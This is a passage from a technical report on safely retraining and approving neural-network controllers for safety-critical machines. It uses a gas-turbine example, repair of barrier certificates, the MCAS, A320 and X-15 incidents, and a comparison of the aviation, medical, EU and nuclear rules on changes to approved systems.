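A proof that a controller has a safety property holds regardless of how the engineers produced the weights. A sound proof method never accepts a version that lacks the property, so a team can submit 50 versions without making a false acceptance more likely. In practice, the verifier may have bugs, and each submission is another chance to run into one.

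A proof can also cover properties that the filter leaves out. For the turbine, engineers could require proof that the fuel command never changes by more than 0.5 percent per second at steady load, which would limit one cause of wear. To save time, they could first check whether the old certificate also holds for the new weights. If the check fails, the new network may still be safe, so they can look for another certificate.

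The main weakness is that the verifier may not reach an answer, especially for a nonlinear machine. A strict rule would then reject a new version that might be safe. This is inconvenient if the new version only saves fuel. If it corrects a dangerous mistake, the operator should also withdraw the old version and run on the backup until a proof succeeds.

### Repairing an old certificate

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a network that already has a barrier certificate. When a new obstacle makes some previously safe states forbidden, they draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old network and certificate outside the box, and look for a new certificate inside.

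Their certificate *B* has the opposite sign from the barrier functions described earlier. It must be zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every forbidden state. From one step to the next, it must satisfy

B(x′) ≤ λB(x), with λ between 0 and 1,

so a machine that starts with *B* at or below zero never reaches a forbidden state.

The first stage of the repair makes the smallest change, adjusting only the last layer of the neural network that serves as the certificate. The conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a standard optimisation program can solve them, which took 8 to 15 seconds in the published results. If the first stage fails, the second also adjusts the controller inside the box. The third stage retrains both the controller and the certificate inside the box.

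When the machine enters or leaves the box, the value of one certificate just after the crossing must also be at most λ times the value of the other just before. Suppose λ is 0.9 on both sides, the old certificate can be as low as −0.5 just before entry, and the new one is at most −0.2 just after. Engineers may multiply the new certificate by a positive factor *s*. Entry then requires −0.2*s* ≤ 0.9 × (−0.5), so *s* must be at least 2.25. If the new certificate can be as low as −0.3 just before exit and the old one is at most −0.8 just after, exit requires −0.8 ≤ 0.9 × (−0.3*s*), so *s* can be at most 2.96. A factor of 2.5 satisfies both conditions. If no factor did, the repair would fail even though each certificate was valid on its own side.

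Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated benchmarks with five new obstacles each, and the repair always succeeded. Retraining the whole controller and certificate within a two-hour limit worked only for the first obstacle on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark, first obstacle | Full retraining | Repair | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 seconds | 68 seconds | 22 times |
| B2 | 1,310 seconds | 50 seconds | 26 times |
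| Mountain car | 1,114 seconds | 322 seconds | 3.5 times |
| Pendulum | No result in 7,200 seconds | 932 seconds | None calculated |

The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times is the mean of the three ratios in the table. The ratio of total times for the same three cases is about nine. The mountain car was much slower to repair because it needed the third stage. Most later repairs were faster, since they could start from an earlier repaired certificate. After five obstacles, the controllers' average score was 16.2 percent below the original.

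The size of the box also affects the repair. On the mountain car and the pendulum, a box at 60 percent of the default size was too small for the repair to work, and one at 140 percent required local retraining.

Retraining a turbine network leaves the forbidden states unchanged, but the new weights may change its commands everywhere, so there is no small region to repair. Engineers could create one by using the new network only inside a box, such as speeds from 98 to 101 percent on hot days, and keeping the old network elsewhere. They would need a new proof only for the box and its edges. Because the method checks a grid of states, a box with many variables could still take too long. The method seems better suited to correcting a known local fault than to replacing the whole network.

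### A change procedure for the turbine

None of these approaches is enough on its own for the turbine. The filter can protect the speed limit whichever network is installed, proofs can cover some properties of each version, and tests have to cover wear and reliance on the backup. Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting an update, which makes it the basis for later versions, from releasing it, which allows the machine to run with it under stated conditions. A turbine network might therefore be accepted after simulation but released only for a 3 percent trim.

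The procedure in this table is a proposal for the example turbine.

| What changed | Assumption it touches | What to rerun | Who approves | How to roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Wear, number of interventions, error in the acceleration estimate | Certificate check, simulated load drops with and without the filter, damage calculation, then a trial at 3 percent trim | Safety engineer outside the training team | Reload the previous weights |
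| Network's lowest air temperature, from −10 to −15 °C | Operational design domain, valve delay in the cold | Data coverage, cold valve tests, all checks for new weights | Safety engineer and authority | Restore the old weights and temperature limit together |
| Filter's speed limit, from 102.9 to 103.0 percent | Certified set of commands, distance from the trip | Filter proof, false-trip calculation, tests of the network with the new filter | Safety engineer and authority | Restore the old filter and the weights tested with it |
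| Type of fuel control valve | Backup delay of 0.1 second, backup rate of 4, fastest possible speed rise | Valve tests, recoverable set, filter proof, trip setpoint, damage calculation | Safety engineer and authority | Refit the old type of valve and restore its settings |
| Control computer | Calculation time, rounding of the weights | Timing tests, proof for the new number format | Safety engineer and authority | Refit the old computer with its software |

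How much a manufacturer may approve on its own depends on the authority and any change plan the authority has accepted. Everyone should agree on the pass criteria before the tests start, and the training team should not be able to change them.

Suppose version 8 of the network uses 1 percent less fuel than version 7. It passes the certificate check, but interventions rise from two to three a month and wear rises by 2 percent. The reserve described earlier has 198 usable flights out of 200, so the turbine could run version 8 for 9,900 flights before it had to return to a gentler controller. The safety engineer could approve version 8 for 5,000 flights and then review the measured wear.

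Small risks also add up over many versions. Zhou and colleagues note that the probability of a violation in at least one of several rounds of updates is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each round. If each monthly version has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a violation while it is in use, the chance of a violation over a year is at most 1.2 percent.

A rollback should restore the full set of weights, filter, settings and permitted conditions that were tested together, because old weights may never have been tested with a new filter. Engineers should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as seven interventions in a month, and carry it out while the turbine is stopped.

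Some effects remain after a rollback. If version 8 runs for 5,000 flights, it uses 100 flights of the wear reserve, and reloading version 7 doesn't restore them. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that restoring a robot's earlier controller can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. If the fuel valve has become slower since version 7 was approved, version 7 may no longer be safe either.

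### MCAS and a change in authority

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when one number changes and the assessment isn't updated. Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with no learned components. It moved the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

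In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

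False readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In 2019, the NTSB found that when Boeing tested its assumptions about how pilots would respond, it did not simulate the specific faults that could activate MCAS by mistake.

The turbine's equivalent would be raising the network's trim from 3 to 10 percent. An engineer could do this by editing one setting, without touching the weights, but the calculation showing that no permitted trim can cause a trip would no longer hold. The procedure should therefore start by identifying which assumptions a change affects, because the size of a code edit is a poor guide to its risk.

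### The A320 and a return to older software

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive for the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, warning that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural capability. Airlines had to replace version L104 of this computer with L103+ before the next flight, though they could make a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

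Most of the affected aircraft needed the earlier software reloaded, although some needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 affected aircraft still needed the change. This case also involved no learning, since both versions were conventional software.

The rollback was fast because an approved earlier version existed and most of the aircraft could still run it. A turbine operator would likewise need an approved earlier version of the neural network that most of the turbines could still run, and a record of which version each turbine runs. If a hardware change had made the last good version unusable across the fleet, the turbines would have to run on their backup controllers.

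### The X-15 and adaptation in flight

One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft had a control system that was closer to online learning. It adjusted its own gain, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised the gain until the controls were on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the resulting small oscillation below a set size. As in online learning, a parameter of the controller changed during operation. But engineers wrote the rule for changing it and used no training data, so this was adaptation rather than machine learning in the modern sense.

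With this method, the aircraft responded in nearly the same way across very different flight conditions, and designers didn't need accurate advance knowledge of its aerodynamics. But pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at the wrong moment, and the gain sometimes rose so high that the aircraft's motion diverged. Earlier flights of the concept on an F-101 were of limited use as evidence, because the X-15's controls were looser, which caused problems when engineers connected the system to an X-15 simulator.

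On 15 November 1967, an X-15 crashed and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only fatal flight accident to a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the sequence. About a minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft later entered a spin, came out of it and went into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive system began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and within another 17 seconds the aircraft was breaking up.

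The electrical fault started the accident, but the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The system had a known tendency to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched the system off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. He was under an extremely high workload at the time, so relying on the pilot to switch the system off is a poor safeguard.

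The turbine's change procedure could not cover a controller that adapts during operation, because the gain changes continuously and nobody has time to approve each new value. Engineers who want such a controller could let it change only a few parameters within fixed ranges, and verify every combination of values and the fastest permitted changes before the turbine starts.

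## What regulators currently allow

The kind of machine a network controls determines whether the manufacturer may install a new version, such as version 8 of the turbine's network, without asking an authority. As of October 2026, the aviation authorities in Europe and the United States plan to approve only networks whose weights stay fixed in service, and they are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm. The US medical regulator can approve a set of future changes in advance. EU product law has a similar provision, but the related duties do not apply yet. This section's numbers for the turbine and an insulin controller are illustrative.

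### European aviation

EASA has no binding rules for learned components. On 10 November 2025 it published a draft for public comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet answered them and that a second proposal would apply the first one's general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

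EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to a person. Level 1 systems help people gather information or decide, Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace, it includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabeled data). Reinforcement learning is left for a later extension.

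In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the draft, EASA says it is capping the criticality of AI systems at first and ruling out adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related ones. Learning must happen offline, and a new version enters service through a controlled, documented change. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a similar cap in EASA's earlier guidance. That guidance excludes learned components that contain items at assurance level A or B, the two most demanding levels, and accepts only offline supervised learning.

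If the example turbine powered an aeroplane, a wrong fuel command could contribute to a burst disk, so fuel control would probably be a level A function. EASA would not accept a network with sole responsibility for it. An applicant might still get under the cap by dividing the function. ARP4754, the industry standard for developing aircraft systems, lets engineers split a level A function between independent parts, with one at level A and the other no lower than level C. In principle, the network could then be at level C behind a level A monitor and backup. The applicant would have to show that the parts are independent, and a shared speed sensor would undermine that argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn that a learned component gets no reduction in level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

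EASA's AI levels suit a fuel controller less well. No pilot could override a bad command in the fraction of a second before a trip, so the controller looks more like Level 3 than Level 2. That would put the network outside the draft's scope.

Until rules exist, EASA can approve individual systems through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the existing rules were not written to cover. EASA reports in its AI roadmap that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects this way. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has consulted on a special condition for machine-learning systems. The consultation document lists difficulties such as guaranteeing that the software has no unintended function and managing the remaining risk from models that people can't fully understand. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first EASA approvals by the end of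 2025.

In one of its objectives, EASA asks for a numerical bound on generalisation, which is how well a model's performance carries over to inputs it has not seen. For the turbine, the applicant might have to show that the average error in fuel flow is at most 0.5 percent on new data, compared with 0.3 percent on the training data. Individual commands could have much larger errors than the average, so the applicant would still need the proofs or the run-time protection described earlier.

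On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from knowledge that people have written down. This guidance is not law, so a fuel controller trained by reinforcement learning still has no settled route to approval.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's personal blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes two ideas that could matter to the turbine. The first is delegated oversight, in which an independent system replaces the human supervisor of a Level 3 system. The turbine's monitor already does something like this. The second is credit for a net safety benefit. If a learned system demonstrably makes operations safer, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one, unless its failure would be catastrophic.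 Both ideas may change after the consultation.

Approvals may also be slow. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. His account is second-hand and seems inconsistent with a draft that already covers Level 2.

### US aviation

The FAA wants experience with real applications before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that, under the agency's roadmap, the first approvals will go to fixed networks with narrow, low-criticality tasks, such as advisory functions at level D.

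When an application raises a problem that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant can settle it in an issue paper, which records the problem and the evidence that will resolve it. Collins Aerospace did this for Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins submitted three kinds of information:

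- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training process
- test results showing that the network meets its requirements

The FAA agreed that this evidence could show compliance, and the approved issue paper applies to several of the agency's equipment standards. The network still had to meet the same assurance requirements as a conventional function at level D. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account. The precedent is useful but narrow, because the network gives advice about altitude and a pilot can ignore bad advice.

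The FAA has also told manufacturers which properties of a trained network it wants them to measure. These properties include how closely the outputs match the data, what the network does outside its operational design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs and the completeness of the data. Another is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. If the turbine's fuel command moved by 4 percent whenever measured speed moved by 0.1 points, sensor noise alone would keep the valve moving. The manufacturer has to turn these properties into requirements and show that the installed network meets them.

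For functions more critical than altitude advice, the FAA has funded research on overarching properties, a possible alternative to tracing every requirement down to code. A product is acceptable under this approach if it has three properties:

- Intent means that the specified behaviour is the behaviour people actually want. A turbine specification that omits disk wear would fail here.
- Correctness means that the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions, for example by keeping the rotor at or below 105 percent.
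- Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond its specification does no unacceptable harm. Needless jitter in the fuel command could violate this.

Innocuity is probably the hardest to show for a network, because its extra behaviour is spread over the same weights as its useful behaviour.

Paul and colleagues applied the three properties to a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A conventional flight management system and autopilot then steer. The researchers had previously studied a level D system and assumed level A this time to make the analysis more demanding. When they chose this example from four candidates, they gave the ability to publish the results a weight of 9 and safety criticality a weight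 of 1. That is reasonable for research, but the study shows only how to structure a level A argument. It does not show that a real level A system has the evidence to support one. The study also does not cover learned control, because the networks are used only for perception.

According to Paul and colleagues, whose study is not FAA policy, the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as the basis for another means of compliance. Another US report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence.

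### The joint standard is still a draft

The FAA and EASA both accept the DO-178C standard for conventional aviation software. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a counterpart for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

ED-324 has not been published, so nobody can use it for an approval yet. From August to mid-September 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. At an FAA meeting that August, the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

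Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027. A level C turbine network trained on examples might therefore fit the first edition, but the same network trained by reinforcement learning would need more guidance than the standard contains.

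The draft adds a development cycle for the model before the usual one for software and hardware. In the first cycle, engineers define requirements, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the model on the aircraft's computer. They must show that the model's performance is preserved there, which they can't do by checking the software and hardware separately.

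A new standard is necessary partly because code coverage, an important measure of how much of a program its tests have exercised, doesn't work for neural networks. Every input exercises every node to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

The FAA thinks the draft standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time for its rulemaking. If the two authorities end up with different requirements, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

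### Retraining under aviation rules

US rules classify changes to an approved design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. A manufacturer can approve it by a method the FAA has already accepted, without first sending the agency the data. A major change needs the FAA's approval. European rules make a similar distinction, and an approved design organisation can approve its own minor changes.

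For an advisory tool, the manufacturer might be able to argue that a retrained network is a minor change. That argument would be hard to make for version 8 of the turbine's network, because the extra disk wear and backup interventions it causes look like an appreciable effect on reliability.

Changing the computer can also reopen the approval, even if the network's weights stay the same. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires an impact analysis whenever the hardware or the development environment changes, to establish which evidence the manufacturer must produce again. EASA told the conference of aviation directors that a tool may not need its own qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A manufacturer could therefore update its training software without qualifying the new version, provided that it fully verified each finished network without relying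 on that software.

As the two authorities describe their approaches, neither lets a manufacturer get approval for a range of future weights in advance.

### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device, under section 515C, which Congress added to the law on medical devices in December 2022. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without another submission. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission. The FDA finalised guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

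An automated insulin system is a good test case because it uses feedback, like the turbine controller. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious or kill them, and the system cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. A plan for retraining the software has three parts.

| Part of the plan | Contents | Possible entry for the insulin controller |
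|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining on data from more adults, with the same sensor, inputs and maximum dose |
| Modification protocol | Data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures | Separate test data, a limit on time spent with low glucose, release to a few users first |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Better average glucose, but perhaps more dangerous lows at night |

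The FDA expects the plan to describe specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, so a general permission to improve the algorithm would not be enough. The device must also keep its intended use. If the FDA had authorised the controller only for adults, a version for small children would need its own review.

The performance test needs a pass criterion. Suppose users of the current version spend 2.0 percent of their time with low glucose, and the plan allows an increase of less than 0.3 percentage points. In a trial, 400 people use both versions, and their average time with low glucose is 0.1 points higher on the new one. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95 percent upper bound on the true increase is

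0.1 + 1.645 × 2/√400 ≈ 0.26 points,

and the new version passes. With only 100 people, the bound would be 0.43 points and the same version would fail. Recorded data can't replace the trial, because a different dose would have changed all the later glucose readings. A simulator could replace some of it, if the manufacturer can show that the simulated patients respond like real ones.

The protocol should compare every new version with the one the FDA reviewed as well as with its predecessor. If each version is compared only with its predecessor, five successive versions can all pass while each is 0.1 points worse than the one before, which makes the last 0.5 points worse than the reviewed version.

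In May 2023 the FDA also cleared a controller that adapts during use. The iLet, an insulin system, starts from the user's body weight and then adjusts its dosing to that person. Engineers designed the algorithm that makes these adjustments, so the adaptation is closer to the X-15's control system than to retraining a neural network. The FDA reviewed the adaptation method as part of the device, and nobody has to approve each user's settings.

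International guidance is moving in the same direction. ISO is preparing a technical specification, *Medical devices*, that deals with the risks of models that need retraining after a period of use and models that learn continuously from patient data.

### EU product law

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in that assessment, so planned offline retraining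 can also avoid a new assessment.

Under the FDA's approach, the agency reviews the plan, whereas the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves. A provider could therefore write the list of permitted changes and be the only one to review it.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national assessment arrangements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

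The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that solely optimises performance or automates a task does not qualify. A network that saves fuel in a power station might therefore escape the high-risk rules, while a learned overspeed monitor would not. An engineer would find this odd, because a wrong fuel command can cause the overspeed. The original definition also included components whose failure endangers people, which could bring the fuel network back under those rules, but the explanation of the new safety function does not address that part.

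Aircraft are largely outside these provisions. Article 108 of the AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of the technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. The article on pre-determined changes is in a different section, so EASA does not have to include it in those rules.

A power-station turbine also has to comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. In its original form, the regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This clearly covers a learned overspeed monitor that keeps changing in service, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose weights stay fixed between updates. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective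 measures. The July 2026 regulation amends the Machinery Regulation too, so a manufacturer can't rely on the 2023 wording alone.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI but no specific route for approving a learned controller. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a 2024 joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US regulators, gives developers general advice. A research report on the website of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recommends analysing the whole system that contains the AI before concentrating on hazards in the AI component, though the report does not commit the regulator. This approach suits the turbine, where the valve, trip and backup determine what a wrong command can do.

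Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules lets operators of US nuclear plants make changes without prior approval unless, among other conditions, the change increases the frequency of an accident more than minimally or could cause a malfunction with a result that the safety analysis has not considered. Retraining a network in a safety-related control system would be hard to justify under this rule, because the operator would have to show that the retrained network can't fail in a new way. A simple, separate limiter on the network's outputs would make this easier, since the safety analysis could already assume the worst command within the limits.

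### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status in October 2026 | Closest category | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Draft rules, with special conditions in the meantime | Fixed model only | Controlled change, with EASA's approval if it is major |
| FAA | Approval through issue papers | Fixed model only | New assurance for each version, with FAA approval if the change is major |
| FDA | In force | Pre-approved range of changes | No new submission for changes within the plan |
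| EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties postponed | Pre-approved range of changes | No new assessment for changes in the original documentation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from January 2027 | Pre-approved range of changes | New assessment if an unplanned change raises risk enough to need new protection |
| US nuclear rules | In force, with nothing specific to AI | New approval each time, for most safety-related control | Prior approval unless the change passes the general test |

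Under the FDA's approach, a pre-approval specifies the kind of change allowed and the tests a new version must pass. Pre-approving a range of weights wouldn't be useful, because the size of a change in weights doesn't reliably indicate how much behavior will change. Even two networks with nearly identical weights may behave differently in a rare state. For the turbine, a plan could permit new weights only if the inputs, operational design domain, filter and trim limit stay the same. It could also set maximum values for disk wear and backup interventions.

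### Strictness or pre-approved change

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI on board aircraft should meet the same standards as any other system, and that black boxes are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their decisions. It also opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. Pilots have an obvious interest in keeping that authority, but they also have to deal with the failures. EASA is less opposed to AI, and told Halldale that limits on criticality and continuous learning let innovation develop within manageable boundaries.

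Congress and the EU legislature have accepted the case for approving changes in advance, at least for medical devices and high-risk AI systems. A manufacturer that must wait for a review of each change may leave a known fault in service for months, or avoid improving the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues have a related concern about aviation, where they fear that duplicated approvals will delay technology that could improve safety. They ask for one common process but not for advance approval of retraining.

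A calculation for the turbine shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the fleet of 100 turbines runs 400,000 hours during a six-month review. The installed network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, so the backup has to correct about four errors while everyone waits. A good new version would halve that to two. A bad one that slipped through the manufacturer's tests might make 40. If *p* is the chance that the new version is bad, installing it immediately gives fewer expected errors only when

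2(1 − p) + 40p < 4,

or when *p* is below about 5 percent.

If monitoring reveals the problem and the operator returns to the old version after one month, the bad version makes about 7 errors in that month and the old one makes about 3 in the remaining five. The total is then about 10 errors instead of 40, and immediate installation is better for any *p* below 25 percent. Pre-approved change is therefore much easier to justify for a fleet with good monitoring and a tested rollback.

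The calculation counts errors that the backup can correct. If the backup fails to correct one error in 50, as the 98 percent estimate for Auto GCAS would imply, then even with the early rollback there is a 1 in 5 chance of at least one uncorrected error after a bad version is installed. An authority may reasonably refuse to leave that decision to the manufacturer when the overspeed trip is the only protection left.
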